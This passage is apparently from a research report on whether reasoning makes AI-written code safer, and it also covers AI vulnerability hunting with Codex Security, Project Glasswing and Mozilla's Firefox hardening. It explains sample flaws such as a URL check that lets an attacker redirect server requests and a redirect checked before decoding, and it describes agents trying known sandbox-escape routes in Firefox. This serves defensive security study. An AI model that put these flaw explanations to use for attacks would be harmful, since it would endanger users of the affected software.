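The security tests may also reject some safe solutions, even after the experts' revisions. Endor Labs leaves a small number of tasks out of its scores because their tests require details that an agent would be very unlikely to guess. It still runs these tasks to check for memorization, since an agent that passes one may have remembered the answer. Other tests accept code that is very different from the original fix. In a library that cleans up web pages, Fable 5.1 passed after rewriting a function of about 300 lines with almost no text in common with that fix.

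The scoring can also count insecure code as secure. A solution is scored as secure if it passes a few tests for one known flaw, but the rest of its code could contain others. Zhao and colleagues describe the tests as a practical proxy for security and don't claim that the tests cover every possible attack. Endor Labs' scoring also used to count failed tests without checking which ones had failed, so a solution for the image library Pillow got credit for security although it had failed the one security test that mattered.

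*Stop Over-Trusting AI Coding Leaderboards* (Ganhotra, 2026) argues that no coding leaderboard deserves trust without a published audit trail. The trail should include checks for leaked answers, any hidden requirements in the tests, and a second score on a cleaner set of tasks. Endor Labs has published parts of such a trail, including scores with and without recalled fixes for some models. A second score on private projects would be more informative, because no model could have seen their fixes in training.

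SusVibes is also limited to Python, and its main results do not separate the effect of reasoning from other differences between models. A later study funded by the security vendor Checkmarx used the same benchmark to examine that effect.

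## Tests of whether more reasoning makes code safer

Several studies test the question of whether reasoning makes code safer more directly than SusVibes does. The weakest compare reasoning models with other models, while better ones vary how much a single model reasons or what it reasons about. Several of the tests come from companies that sell code security tools and so benefit if AI-written code looks unsafe.

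### Reasoning models compared with other models

Veracode's *GenAI Code Security Report* (2026) found that reasoning models wrote secure code in 56% of its tasks on average, compared with 51% for other models. Veracode, which sells tools for finding and fixing vulnerabilities, has tested more than 100 models over four rounds.

Each model completes the same 80 functions, five for each combination of four programming languages and four kinds of weakness. Part of each function is missing, and a comment describes what that part should do without mentioning security. Veracode's static analysis tool then checks the code. Veracode runs no functional tests, so a function that left out the risky operation would count as secure, but this was extremely rare in a small sample checked by hand.

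The gap between the two groups is four or five tasks out of 80. Veracode suggests that reasoning works like an internal code review, but the comparison can't confirm this. Reasoning models are newer on average, and Veracode's scores have risen slightly since 2023, so some of the gap may come from the models' age. The two groups also differ in training data. Size probably matters less, since the largest models averaged 53% and the two groups of smaller models averaged 51%. The 11 models in the latest round ranged from 50% to 68%, a much wider spread than the gap between reasoning models and the rest.

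The kind of weakness made far more difference. Models chose the secure option in 83% of the SQL injection tasks and 87% of those on cryptographic algorithms. They did so in only 15% of the tasks on cross-site scripting, where a web page runs a script that an attacker supplied, and 12% of those on log injection, where an attacker forges log entries. Veracode's explanation is that a parameterised query is safe wherever the data came from, while avoiding the other two weaknesses requires identifying whether a variable holds user input. That often isn't clear from a single function, and more reasoning can't recover information missing from the prompt.

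A comparison by Sonar, which sells the code analysis tool SonarQube, is even harder to interpret because it involves two different models. Code from Claude Sonnet 4.5 had 198 vulnerabilities of the highest severity per million lines, and code from Opus 4.5 with thinking turned on had 44. Sonar took this as a sign that the reasoning mode improves security, but the change of model could also explain the difference. In the same data, the rate fell by about two-thirds between GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.2, from 53 to 16, even though both ran at high effort.

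### GPT-5 at four effort settings

Testing one model at several settings removes these differences. For Sonar's *How Reasoning Impacts LLM Coding Models*, the company ran GPT-5 on more than 4,400 Java tasks at each of four effort levels:

| Effort | Tests passed | Lines of code | Cost | Path traversal and injection, share of vulnerabilities | Poor handling of input/output errors, share of vulnerabilities |
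|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Minimal | 75.4% | 490,010 | $22 | 20.0% | 30.0% |
| Low | 80.5% | 561,325 | $47 | 0% | 51.0% |
| Medium | 82.0% | 611,112 | $64 | 1.7% | 35.6% |
| High | 81.8% | 727,154 | $189 | 0% | 43.8% |

Path traversal lets someone reach files outside the folder a program is meant to use. Sonar, which sells static analysis tools, concludes that more reasoning removes common, well-understood flaws and replaces them with subtler ones that need careful static analysis to detect.

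The last two columns are shares, and a share can rise because other flaws disappear. Sarkar (2025), who also wrote the effort comparison, reported a total of only 60 vulnerabilities at minimal effort in an earlier article. The percentages for the other levels fit totals of 49 at low effort, 59 at medium and 73 at high. If those totals are right, path traversal and injection flaws fell from 12 at minimal effort to none at low, one at medium and none at high. Error-handling flaws did become more common, with counts of 18, 25, 21 and 32 from minimal to high effort. Vulnerabilities of the highest severity fell from 21 at minimal effort to 6 at low, then rose to 17 at medium and 22 at high.

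In these figures, nearly all the security benefit came from the first step up from minimal effort. High effort cost four times as much as low effort and produced more vulnerabilities, partly because the model wrote more code. The counts are small, so some of the differences could be due to chance.

The mix of security flaws can also change between models at the same reasoning effort. In *OpenAI GPT-5.6 Sol and Terra*, Sonar ran every model at medium effort, and the security risk still shifted to different kinds of flaw between GPT-5.5 and GPT-5.6 Sol.

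### Thinking turned on and off

*A.S.E* (Lian, Wang and colleagues, 2025) tested several models with and without thinking and concluded that thinking can make code less secure. The benchmark comes from several universities and the technology company Tencent, which develops the Hunyuan models. One Hunyuan model placed 21st of the 26 tested.

The 120 tasks come from web projects with known vulnerabilities, including altered copies that make memorised answers less useful. The model receives a file with the vulnerable code removed, along with related files, and has to return a patch, a change in a format that software can apply to the project. A patch counts as usable if it applies cleanly and passes basic checks, and as secure if static analysis then finds fewer vulnerabilities than in the original project. A patch that can't be applied therefore lowers both scores.

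This matters because thinking often led to unusable patches. Dividing the security score by the usable share gives a rough idea of how secure the usable patches were:

| Model | Secure, without → with thinking | Usable, without → with thinking | Secure share of usable patches |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 46.7% → 44.7% | 91.6% → 89.9% | 51% → 50% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 34.8% → 34.1% | 92.4% → 76.8% | 38% → 44% |
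| Claude Opus 4 | 32.0% → 30.7% | 85.8% → 79.8% | 37% → 38% |
| Qwen3 235B | 48.0% → 24.5% | 82.1% → 46.9% | 59% → 52% |

For the Claude models, the drop in security comes mostly or entirely from patches that didn't work. In one SQL injection task, Claude Sonnet 4 with thinking wrote a safe, parameterised query, but its patch didn't match the file and couldn't be applied. A coding agent would have seen the error and tried again, but the models in this test had no tools. Qwen3's code was less secure with thinking even by the adjusted measure, but its two versions were trained separately, so they differed in more than thinking.

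In *Compared to What?*, Shaw (2026) found that extended thinking had a small benefit when a model wrote infrastructure code, the files that specify which servers, storage and permissions a cloud provider should set up. Shaw gave Claude Opus 4.6 the same tasks with no reasoning, with an instruction to reason step by step, and with Anthropic's extended thinking turned on. On 60 simple tasks, extended thinking reduced flaws per cloud resource by 13.2%. The instruction reduced them by 1.3%, which could easily be chance.

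However, the model hardly used its extended thinking. On a simple task, it typically wrote 29 reasoning tokens, about a sentence or two, before an answer of almost 900 tokens. Anthropic's interface also required a temperature of 1.0 with thinking on, while the other two versions ran at 0.2. Temperature controls how randomly the model chooses each token, so this difference may account for some of the reduction. The benefit was no longer statistically significant after Shaw corrected for the number of comparisons between models.

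### Reasoning harder or writing a threat model

Ilya Kabanov of the research organisation The Weather Report compared several ways of getting models to write safer code. Checkmarx, which sells application security tools, initiated and paid for the study. According to Checkmarx's *Capability Without Security*, The Weather Report kept full control of the design, analysis and conclusions.

Kabanov gave 200 tasks to two Google models (Gemini 3.1 Pro and 3.5 Flash), OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8. Some tasks came from CyberSecEval, which uses short pieces of code, and others from SusVibes. Lagonsin (2026), in *AI coding models make working code, not secure code*, reports these results:

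| Instruction | Result |
|---|---|
| None | 24–36% of answers both worked and were secure |
| Follow security best practice | 1 to 8 points better on SusVibes |
| Reason harder | No better on security, and half as many working solutions |
| Write a threat model first | 43–49% worked and were secure |
| Write a threat model, then do a security review | 47–56% worked and were secure |

A threat model is a written account of how someone might misuse the software and what the code must do to prevent it. The threat model and the review made a run four to five times as expensive as writing the code alone. (Checkmarx gives the 24–36% as a share of the working code only. Since 83–95% of the answers worked, that would make the starting figures a few points lower.)

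Lagonsin doesn't explain why telling the model to reason harder halved the number of working solutions. Some runs may have reached a token or time limit before the model finished. The paper also doesn't make clear which measure of security stayed flat. If the number of secure solutions stayed the same while the number of working ones halved, the secure share of working solutions would have doubled. The result is good evidence against using this instruction in practice, but it doesn't show that longer reasoning makes code less safe.

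Adding a threat model also makes the model write more, so Kabanov's comparison doesn't hold length constant. But asking the model to reason harder adds length too, and that didn't help. The gain more likely comes from the threat model directing the reasoning to what could go wrong in the particular task. Still, Kabanov found several cases where a model's planning notes described the right defence but its code left it out.

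### A check that missed the dangerous characters

Han, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *SecReason*, looked for this gap in complete reasoning traces. They used six open models because developers such as OpenAI and Google provide only summaries. The models attempted 173 tasks in five programming languages, 97 from a benchmark called CWEval and 76 from another called SecCodeBench. This table shows how often code that passed the functional tests failed a security test:

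| Model | Insecure, CWEval | Insecure, SecCodeBench | Reasoning tokens after the draft, CWEval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.6-35B-A3B | 35.6% | 61.0% | 1,472 |
| Gemma-4-26B-A4B | 34.9% | 61.3% | 627 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 20.5% | 52.4% | 6,028 |
| MiniMax-M3 | 26.1% | 61.1% | 343 |
| GLM-5.3-Flash | 13.2% | 42.6% | 217 |
| Kimi-K3 | 19.1% | 44.3% | 229 |

The last column is there because these models usually write a full draft of the code inside the trace and then keep reasoning, which gives them a chance to review the draft before they answer. DeepSeek's model wrote almost 28 times as much after its draft as GLM did, but its code was insecure more often. The models differ in other ways, so this is weak evidence about the effect of length, but it shows that a long review does not guarantee secure code.

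In one task, Qwen had to build a web address from a prefix supplied by the user and a domain that the program trusts. Early in its trace, the model noted that a prefix containing `#` or `?` would be invalid. In simplified form, the task and the two possible checks were:

```
url = "https://" + prefix + "." + trusted_domain

reject if prefix is empty or contains "/"               # what the model wrote
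reject if prefix is empty or contains "/", "#" or "?"   # what its trace called for
```

In a web address, `#` and `?` mark the end of the part that names the server. If the prefix is another server's name followed by `#`, the trusted domain no longer counts as part of the server's name, and the program sends its request to a server the user chose. This weakness is called server-side request forgery.

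The model drafted the check, reviewed it, concluded that it was sufficient and delivered it unchanged. The correct information was in the trace, but the model didn't compare the finished check with its earlier notes. The check would also have passed a functional test with ordinary prefixes.

Models sometimes catch their own mistakes. When Han and colleagues ran a scanner over the reasoning traces behind secure answers, it raised 70 alarms. In 45 of these cases, the draft was vulnerable and the model repaired it later in the same trace without help. Checking only the final code would miss these repairs.

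### Recognising a flaw without fixing it

Han and colleagues also gave Qwen and Gemma tasks on which the same models had previously produced insecure code, and told them that their code would run under strict security requirements and that they should reread their drafts and fix any weaknesses. The instruction helped a lot, but 187 runs still produced working but insecure code.

The researchers read all 187 traces. In 72% of them, about 135, the model had identified the potential vulnerability. Sometimes it decided against a defence because the prompt hadn't asked for one, or because it assumed another part of the system would handle the problem. In other cases it added an incomplete defence, such as a check that blocked private network addresses but let the program follow redirects. In the remaining 28%, the model reviewed its code for unrelated risks and missed the vulnerability.

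*SoK* (2026), a review of research on secure code generation, calls this the "knowledge-actuation gap". The term covers several failures that need different remedies. If the model omits a defence because its reasoning treats it as someone else's job, a clearer instruction may be enough. If it writes an incomplete defence, a person or a tool has to test the code.

Telling a model to write secure code can also make it reason more about security without making that reasoning more relevant. In *Décalage*, Mahmud, Tasnim and colleagues (2026) had four small models write C++ code from requirements documents, with and without an instruction to make it secure. The instruction raised the share of reasoning steps about security from 7.1% to 18.1%. The increase was about as large for requirements that had little to do with security as for security-related ones. Fewer of the steps referred to specific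 pieces of code.

The code itself changed less. The share of functions with a recognisable check rose from 23% to 39%, but at least half of the functions whose reasoning mentioned a check contained none. The researchers detected checks by searching for patterns in the text, so they may have missed some. The models had at most 3 billion parameters, far fewer than leading models have, so the exact rates are weak evidence about current coding agents.

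### Requirements and warnings from outside

Sometimes a model leaves out a defence because nobody told it what the program needed. *Applying Security by Design at the Point of Execution* (2026) tested this by giving a model the security requirements for each of 59 tasks. The number of tasks for which the code passed every security test rose from 26 to 46. But the number for which the code was both secure and working didn't rise significantly, mostly because the stricter code failed functional tests that depended on values the task hadn't stated.

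Requirements in a prompt still don't tell a model whether the code it has written meets them. Han and colleagues therefore built a tool, also called SecReason, that scans the draft while the model is still reasoning. If a rule matches, the tool pauses the model and adds a warning to the trace. The warning names the flaw, quotes the code and suggests a repair, and the model continues from there. They compared this with other forms of help on tasks where the unaided model had produced insecure code. The table gives the share of runs that were both secure and working:

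| Help | Qwen, CWEval | Qwen, SecCodeBench | Gemma, CWEval | Gemma, SecCodeBench |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 14.4% | 10.8% | 4.5% | 8.6% |
| Instruction to review the draft | 66.2% | 57.4% | 63.9% | 55.5% |
| Instruction plus a guide to the relevant weakness | 87.7% | 64.6% | 91.0% | 67.7% |
| Warning after the answer | 84.6% | 67.2% | 96.1% | 77.3% |
| Warning during the reasoning | 88.2% | 72.8% | 98.1% | 81.4% |

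The scores without help are low partly because the researchers chose tasks on which the models had failed. A second attempt would probably do somewhat better by luck alone, but luck can't explain gains this large.

Warnings helped mostly by telling the model how to fix a flaw as well as where it was. Warnings during the reasoning did slightly better than warnings after the answer and used fewer tokens, but removing the suggested repair had a larger effect. Without it, the share of secure, working code fell by 20 percentage points for Qwen and 26 for Gemma.

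These results depend on an unusually good scanner. Han and colleagues used a language model to write its rules from insecure answers to the same tasks. When they wrote rules from half of the tasks, the rules caught 97% of the vulnerabilities in that half and only 7% in the other. With standard public rules, the share of secure, working runs rose only from 12.6% to 27.7% for Qwen and from 6.9% to 23.2% for Gemma. The figures in the table therefore show how well a model can use a correct warning, and a team with an ordinary scanner should expect much smaller gains.

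### Training models to reason about security

If models can recognise flaws but often don't look for them, training might make them look by default. *SecPI* (Wang, Mündler and colleagues, 2026) tested this idea on open reasoning models. In one example, QwQ 32B, a reasoning model from Alibaba, wrote a function that greets a user by name on a web page, but the code was vulnerable to cross-site scripting. When reminded to write secure code, the model reasoned about security but only removed spaces around the name, which didn't fix the flaw.

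To build the training data, the researchers selected 1,327 ordinary programming problems where a security flaw was possible. They prompted DeepSeek-R1 to list the CWE types that might apply, write the code, and then check and revise it. They fine-tuned other models on R1's traces and answers but left out the security prompt, so that the models would learn to reason this way without being told to.

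Training a 32-billion-parameter model cost less than $100. The share of QwQ's answers that were both secure and working rose from 48.2% to 62.2% on CWEval, but only from about 18% to 22% on BaxBench, where a model has to write a complete web server program. Averaged over four models, the share of working BaxBench programs that were secure rose by 23 percentage points, but many programs still didn't work.

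A version trained only on injection flaws also did better on memory flaws, so the training taught the model more than a list of specific repairs. But the models learned from R1's code as well as its reasoning, so to show that the reasoning caused the improvement, the researchers would have to compare them with models trained on the same code without the reasoning traces.

Wang, Peng and colleagues (2026) come closer to making that comparison in *SecureVibe*, this time with coding agents. Several of the researchers work at Microsoft, which sells coding agents. They first compared GPT-5.6 Sol with a weaker model, Qwen 3.5 35B, on SusVibes tasks where both produced working code. Qwen was less than half as likely to plan for the hidden security risk and test for it.

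They also compared GPT-5.6 Sol's secure and insecure solutions. Writing the relevant defence into the code had a correlation of 0.47 with passing the security tests, compared with 0.29 for planning and 0.20 for testing. All three correlations are modest (a perfect one would be 1), but their order suggests that having a plan matters less than carrying it out.

The researchers then trained Qwen on examples of security planning and test writing as well as coding. This worked better than a coding-only training set of about the same size. Training on secure solutions alone made the agent better at producing working code but did not reliably make that code safer, so it seems the agent also needed examples of how to find and check security problems.

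In one version, the researchers added reinforcement learning with a reward of 0.5 for code that works but is insecure and 1 for code that works and is secure. This fixes the problem with DeepSeek-R1's rewards in the online shop example. If four attempts at the surname search all work but only two use parameterised queries, the rewards are 1, 1, 0.5 and 0.5. The secure attempts then have an advantage of +1 and the vulnerable ones −1, whereas all four would have an advantage of zero under DeepSeek-R1's rewards.

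SecureVibe raised the share of secure, working solutions by 6.9 points on BaxBench. On SusVibes tasks with weakness types absent from the training data, the gain was 11.5 points. The agent also improved at ordinary coding by up to 4.1 points on SWE-bench Verified, so training for security does not have to make a model less useful.

### Length, subject and feedback

The results conflict less than they seem to, because the tests changed different things. Sonar mainly changed how long GPT-5 reasoned, while Kabanov's threat models changed what the language models reasoned about. Han and colleagues used warnings to give the model information about its code that its own reasoning had not produced.

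Their token counts come closest to separating the effect of how much a model writes from the effect of what it writes about. On SecCodeBench, Qwen used an average of 5,771 tokens without help and 5,704 when told to review its draft for weaknesses. The share of secure, working code rose from 10.8% to 57.4%. With the guide to the relevant weakness, Qwen used 5,385 tokens and reached 64.6%. Longer output can't explain those gains. Gemma's results are less clear because it wrote more when told to review its draft.

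A little reasoning may be enough for a model to apply a familiar rule, such as using parameterised queries, which would explain why GPT-5's injection flaws almost vanished at low reasoning effort. For less familiar flaws, more reasoning helps only if the model considers the right risk and implements the defence correctly. A developer who knows what a feature has to protect will probably gain more by stating it in the request than by raising the effort setting.

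A coding agent may also run more tests at higher effort, but repeating the same functional tests would not have exposed Qwen's faulty web address check. The agent would have had to write a test with `#` in the prefix. SecureVibe's training included practice in writing this kind of security test.

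## Project Glasswing and Codex Security: models that look for vulnerabilities

SecureVibe trained an agent to look for flaws in code it had just written. OpenAI and Anthropic also use models to look for flaws in other people's programs, some of them decades old. OpenAI's tool for this is Codex Security. Anthropic's main effort is Project Glasswing, which gave selected organisations access to Claude Mythos Preview, a model withheld from general release because of its hacking ability. Both companies report thousands of findings, but these include suspected flaws that nobody has checked.

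### Looking for a guarantee that fails

Codex Security reads a piece of code together with the rest of the project to work out what the code is meant to guarantee. It then looks for a case where the guarantee fails and, where possible, runs the code to confirm the failure. OpenAI's *Why Codex Security Doesn’t Include a SAST Report* (2026) explains this method and contrasts it with SAST, which is static analysis that looks for security flaws.

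One of OpenAI's examples is a web program that redirects users to another address. It should send them only to approved sites. In simplified form, the code is:

```
address = request["redirect_url"]
if not approved(address): reject
redirect(decode(address))
```

Web addresses can contain encoded characters, which `decode` turns back into ordinary ones. The second line checks the address before decoding, but the third line uses it after decoding, so the program may approve one address and send the user to another. A safer version would decode the address first, then check and use the decoded text.

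A static analysis tool can follow the address from the request to the redirect and detect the check in between, but it usually can't determine whether the check still works after decoding. It misses the flaw if its rules treat the check as safe, and if they ignore the check, it also warns about pages where the check is sound.

Codex Security can test such a suspicion in several ways. It can copy the few lines that handle the address into a small separate program and fuzz that. For complicated conditions on numbers, it can use a solver, a program that determines whether any input meets all the conditions. The best evidence is a full demonstration, in which the agent builds the project in an isolated environment and makes it fail. The agent may test code even when a programmer has left a comment that it is safe.

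Some flaws don't involve a dangerous flow of data. For example, tracing the surname through the online shop's program would not reveal that the page fails to check who is asking for the orders.

Anthropic sells a similar scanner. According to Anthropic's *Claude Security is now in public beta*, it reads source code, traces data and examines how parts of a program interact, instead of searching for known patterns. Static analysis tools also trace data, so the main difference is what the model can infer about the code's purpose.

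### Why OpenAI doesn't start from a list of warnings

OpenAI chose not to have the agent start from a static analysis report and separate the real flaws from the false positives, partly because a list of warnings might keep the agent in the parts of the program that the other tool had already searched. The warnings also contain assumptions, such as which checks are adequate, and an agent that starts from them may only confirm or dismiss each warning. OpenAI adds that starting from a report would make it harder to measure what the agent can find for itself.

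The difficulty of measurement is a bigger problem for OpenAI than for its customers. The other two reasons are plausible, but OpenAI doesn't report testing the agent with and without such a list. In Han and colleagues' experiments, warnings from a very accurate scanner helped models repair code they had already reviewed and got wrong, so another tool's findings can also help.

OpenAI still recommends static analysis for enforcing coding standards and catching simple, known flaws across a lot of code. A security team can run both static analysis and Codex Security and compare the results.

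### What Codex Security has found

OpenAI first tested the tool privately under another name, as a GPT-5 agent described in OpenAI's *Introducing Aardvark*. It opened Codex Security to paying customers in March 2026. OpenAI's *Codex Security now in research preview* describes three steps:

1. The agent writes a threat model of the project, covering what the program does, what it trusts and where it is most exposed. The security team can edit this.
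2. The agent uses the threat model to search for flaws, ranks them by their likely effect and tests them in isolation where it can.
3. The agent proposes a patch for each flaw, which people can review and merge.

If a user changes the severity of a finding, the tool can use that correction to update the threat model. Kabanov's study found that writing a threat model first also helped models write safer code, so this step may be useful for both finding vulnerabilities and writing code.

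Over 30 days, Codex Security scanned more than 1.2 million commits from outside projects and reported 10,561 high-severity findings and 792 critical ones, or about one critical finding for every 1,500 commits. OpenAI takes the low rate as a sign that the tool produces little noise, but a low rate doesn't show that the findings are correct. OpenAI doesn't say how many of them developers confirmed.

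Codex Security's false positive figures are also hard to interpret. OpenAI reports that the rate fell by more than half during the private test but doesn't give the rate itself, so it could have fallen from 80% to 38% or from 10% to 4%. Findings with exaggerated severity fell by more than 90%, again from an unstated level. The 14 CVEs that came from OpenAI's scans of open-source projects are firmer evidence, though other people had also reported two of those flaws. The projects include GnuTLS, which encrypts network connections, and the code-hosting program GOGS.

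### Tests by outsiders

The closest independent evidence comes from tests of ordinary coding agents. In *AI security benchmark 2026* (2026), a consultant at the software company EPAM tested 15 models on a real project of about 350,000 lines. The program sent users' browsers a secret key that its servers accepted as proof that a request came from a trusted internal service. To explain the flaw, a model had to connect code in several parts of the project.

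Claude Opus 4.7 scored highest, at 94%, followed by GPT-5.5 at 93%. Some of the other models found the flaw but placed it below less important problems. EPAM ran three of the smaller models three times each:

| Model | Runs that found the flaw | Runs that ranked it first |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 mini | 3 of 3 | 3 of 3 |
| GPT-5 mini | 3 of 3 | 2 of 3 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 3 of 3 | 0 of 3 |

A security engineer who read only the top of Haiku's reports would have started with the wrong problem. Longer reports weren't better either. Claude Opus 4.6 wrote the longest, with 47 findings, and lost points for rating too many of them critical.

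EPAM's test covers only one flaw, and most models had a single run. EPAM also prompted the models to focus on key handling and on secrets exposed to the browser, which is a strong hint, so the scores probably overstate how often the models would find such a flaw when told only to review the whole project.

Patches written by models need checking too. In *Frontier Models’ Vulnerability Patches are Often F.L.A.W.E.D*, Mierczuk, Michaels and Hoodlet tested OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8 on six serious and complicated CVEs. A patch counted as a success only if it closed every known way to exploit the flaw and didn't wrongly change how the program worked. Both models had low success rates. They often fixed only some of the vulnerable code, or added checks that passed the tests but left the underlying fault in place.

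The researchers, at the password manager company 1Password, chose difficult flaws and sometimes gave the models incomplete or incorrect information. Easier flaws and better instructions would probably raise the success rate. The test did not include Codex Security's own patching step, but the results are a good reason to check more about its patches than whether the original demonstration still works.

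### Who could use Claude Mythos Preview

Anthropic announced the model and the programme together on 7 April 2026 (*Project Glasswing*, 2026). The 11 outside launch partners included Apple, Google, Microsoft and the Linux Foundation, and more than 40 other organisations that build or maintain important software also got access. Anthropic promised up to $100 million of free use and donated $4 million to open-source security groups.

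Anthropic wanted these organisations to fix their software before other people had models with similar abilities. It extended the programme to about 150 more organisations in June, according to Anthropic's *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026). Since October, security professionals have been able to apply for one of three levels of access to its strongest models, including the newer Mythos 5.1.

At launch, Anthropic described several flaws that maintainers had already fixed. One was a 27-year-old flaw in OpenBSD, an operating system known for its security. Another was a 16-year-old flaw in FFmpeg, which processes video. Automated tests had run the faulty line five million times without exposing the flaw. Even repeated tests can miss a flaw that appears only with particular values, but a model that reads the code may be able to work out which values matter.

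On 22 May, Anthropic published a first update, also titled *Project Glasswing* (2026), which reported that Anthropic and about 50 partners had found more than 10,000 high-severity or critical vulnerabilities. Outsiders can't check most of these, because companies usually keep flaws private until users have had time to install the fixes.

The update gave more detail on Anthropic's own search of over 1,000 open-source projects. Mythos Preview had produced 23,019 candidate vulnerabilities and rated 6,202 of them high or critical severity. Outside security firms, and in a few cases Anthropic, had assessed 1,752 of those 6,202. They confirmed that 1,587 of the 1,752 (90.6%) were real and that 1,094 (62.4%) were both real and high or critical. Almost a third of the real flaws were less serious than the model had estimated.

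Anthropic applied the 62.4% rate to all 6,202 findings and estimated that the model had found nearly 3,900 serious flaws in open-source code. This estimate assumes that the findings assessed so far were typical of the rest.

### How Mozilla handled the Firefox bugs

Mozilla, which develops the Firefox browser, has documented its work with Mythos Preview in unusual detail. *Behind the Scenes Hardening Firefox with Claude Mythos Preview* (2026) explains how the team found and fixed the bugs, and Mozilla also published 12 of the bug reports.

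The team had tried having earlier models, such as GPT-4 and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, read risky code and list possible flaws, but there were too many false positives to use this method widely. In February 2026, Anthropic sent Mozilla a first set of bugs. After fixing them, Mozilla built a harness on top of its existing fuzzing system so that an agent could write and run a test for each suspected bug.

Mozilla began with Claude Opus 4.6 and watched the agents work so it could improve their instructions. It then ran many agents at once on separate virtual machines, each searching one file. In the basic instruction, Mozilla told the model that the code contained a bug and asked it to find the bug and build a test case. This could easily encourage a model to invent bugs, but the team can reject a reported bug if no test reproduces the failure.

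Besides finding bugs, Mozilla had to remove duplicates, triage the reports, write and review patches, test them and get them into a release. More than 100 people contributed code. With this system in place, the team could switch to Mythos Preview easily when it got access.

Mozilla fixed 423 security bugs in April, compared with 20 to 30 in a typical month of 2025. It gave exact figures for two of the sources and split the rest roughly into thirds:

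| How the bug was found | Bugs fixed in April |
|---|---|
| Mythos Preview, fixed in Firefox 150 | 271 |
| Mythos Preview, fixed in other releases | about 37 |
| Other models in the same system | about 37 |
| Fuzzing and other internal methods | about 37 |
| Reports from outside Mozilla | 41 |

Models therefore found about four-fifths of the bugs. Some had been in the browser for 15 or 20 years, so the April total includes a backlog of old mistakes and doesn't measure how many new ones Firefox developers make each month.

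Mozilla rated 180 of the 271 bugs fixed in Firefox 150 as high severity, 80 as moderate and 11 as low. Even with a high-severity bug, an attacker would usually need other flaws to take over the browser, because Firefox runs code from websites in a sandbox, a restricted process with limited access to the rest of the computer. Mozilla bases its ratings on symptoms such as a use-after-free instead of trying to build a working attack for each bug, and it uses the time saved to find and fix more bugs.

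Some of the agents' attacks failed because of an earlier change to Firefox's design. Researchers had previously escaped the sandbox by altering certain shared JavaScript objects, and Mozilla had responded by preventing changes to those objects by default, rather than fixing each case separately. The logs showed the agents trying this route many times without success, so the change also protected Firefox against models that didn't exist when Mozilla made it.

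Mozilla had advantages that many projects lack. Its staff know the browser, it already had a large fuzzing system, and it could assign people to the fixes. In most open-source projects, volunteer maintainers have to do this work.

### What the ledger figures mean

Anthropic publishes a ledger of the open-source flaws it has reported or plans to report. At first, an entry contains little more than a date and a hash, a code computed from the details of the flaw. When Anthropic later publishes the details, anyone can recompute the hash to confirm that they match the original entry. The ledger covers only flaws that Anthropic handles itself. Cornelißen (2026) points out in *Glasswing* that it omits flaws that partners such as Microsoft and Cisco find and fix in their own software.

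A dashboard from Anthropic (2026) shows how far the findings had got by 2 November:

| Stage | Findings |
|---|---|
| Candidates produced by the models | 37,966 |
| Reviewed by outside security firms | 6,376 |
| Confirmed by those firms | 6,009 |
| Reported to maintainers after review | 1,862 |
| Reported to maintainers without that review | 3,225 |
| Acknowledged by maintainers | 3,635 |
| Patched by maintainers | 629 |

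A week later, VulnCheck's critical review, *After 7-months, Glasswing Overwelms Maintainers with Underwhelming Findings* (2026), gave a lower number of fixes, counting 217 flaws marked fixed in the ledger. *Anthropic's Glasswing Finds Many Security Flaws Yet Delivers Few Fixes* (Poireault, 2026) lists the other entries as 4,866 reported to maintainers, 193 not yet reported, 1,654 duplicates and 419 withdrawn.

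The ledger labels 217 flaws "fixed", but more than that have been repaired. Cornelißen found that the dashboard's 629 patched flaws include those 217, so the other 412 have a patch but no "fixed" label in the ledger. Most of these 412 are probably among the 4,866. The labels may lag because Anthropic waits before it publishes the details of a patched flaw.

The trend also depends on which figure is used. VulnCheck reports that the ledger gained only 15 fixes between early September and November. *The Anthropic Glasswing Receipts Are Starting to Trickle In* (Garrity, 2026) reports that the dashboard listed 421 patched flaws in September. By November it listed 629, a gain of 208. The share of reported flaws that maintainers had patched rose from 6% in May (97 of 1,596), according to a copy of the figures hosted by Openwall (2026), to 12% in November (629 of 5,087).

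Even 12% means that maintainers had not patched most of the reported flaws, though many of the reports were recent. In September the ledger listed only 2,096 reported flaws as awaiting a fix, so at least 2,770 of the 4,866 entered that category later. Anthropic normally allows 90 days before it publishes a flaw. VulnCheck's comparison of 217 fixes with all 37,966 candidates is less useful, since maintainers can't fix flaws that nobody has reported to them.

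Not all of the 4,866 are confirmed vulnerabilities either. Most of Anthropic's reports went to maintainers without review by an outside firm, sometimes because the maintainers had asked for all findings. The firms had also confirmed thousands of findings that had not reached maintainers through the reviewed route. Some of those were duplicates or already known, but Anthropic also says it lacks the capacity to report all the real ones.

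Anthropic's true positive rate of 94.2% applies only to the 6,376 findings that the firms reviewed, about 17% of the candidates. Anthropic prioritizes critical and high-severity findings, so the reviewed group may differ from the rest. Anthropic's *About this dashboard* (2026) explains that true positives include flaws that someone had already reported and flaws that the maintainer is unlikely to fix. The rate therefore measures how often the firms considered a flaw real, not how often a report was useful to the maintainer.

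Anthropic's ledger defines a duplicate as a flaw that matches another of Anthropic's own findings. The large number of duplicates therefore isn't evidence for VulnCheck's view that other people are finding the same flaws while Anthropic waits to report them. Duplicates make up more than a fifth of the ledger, so the 37,966 candidates probably include many repeats as well. Garrity's September review is better evidence of harmful delay, because it found 18 flaws that maintainers had patched before Anthropic reported them.

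That review also compared severity ratings for the flaws in the ledger that both Claude and the maintainer had rated. Claude rated 91.5% of them high or critical, while maintainers gave those ratings to only 51.3%. Maintainers may judge severity better because they know how people use their software, but this comparison covers only a small group of flaws.

VulnCheck had linked 442 CVEs to Anthropic by November and knew of attackers exploiting only two of them. It takes this as a sign that the danger was exaggerated. Attackers may have little use for most of these flaws, but maintainers may also have fixed some before anyone could exploit them. CVE counts are also a poor measure of the number of bugs. For example, Mozilla grouped 316 internally found bugs in Firefox 150 under three CVEs.

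Both sides have a commercial interest, since Anthropic sells its models and a security scanner and VulnCheck sells vulnerability data. The dashboard supports VulnCheck's complaint that finding flaws has outpaced fixing them, and Anthropic said much the same in May.

### How much credit should reasoning get?

Anthropic attributes Mythos Preview's security abilities to the model's strong coding and reasoning skills. Neither Anthropic's published counts nor OpenAI's figures for Codex Security separate the effect of reasoning from the effects of a model's other training, its tools or the amount of computing it used.

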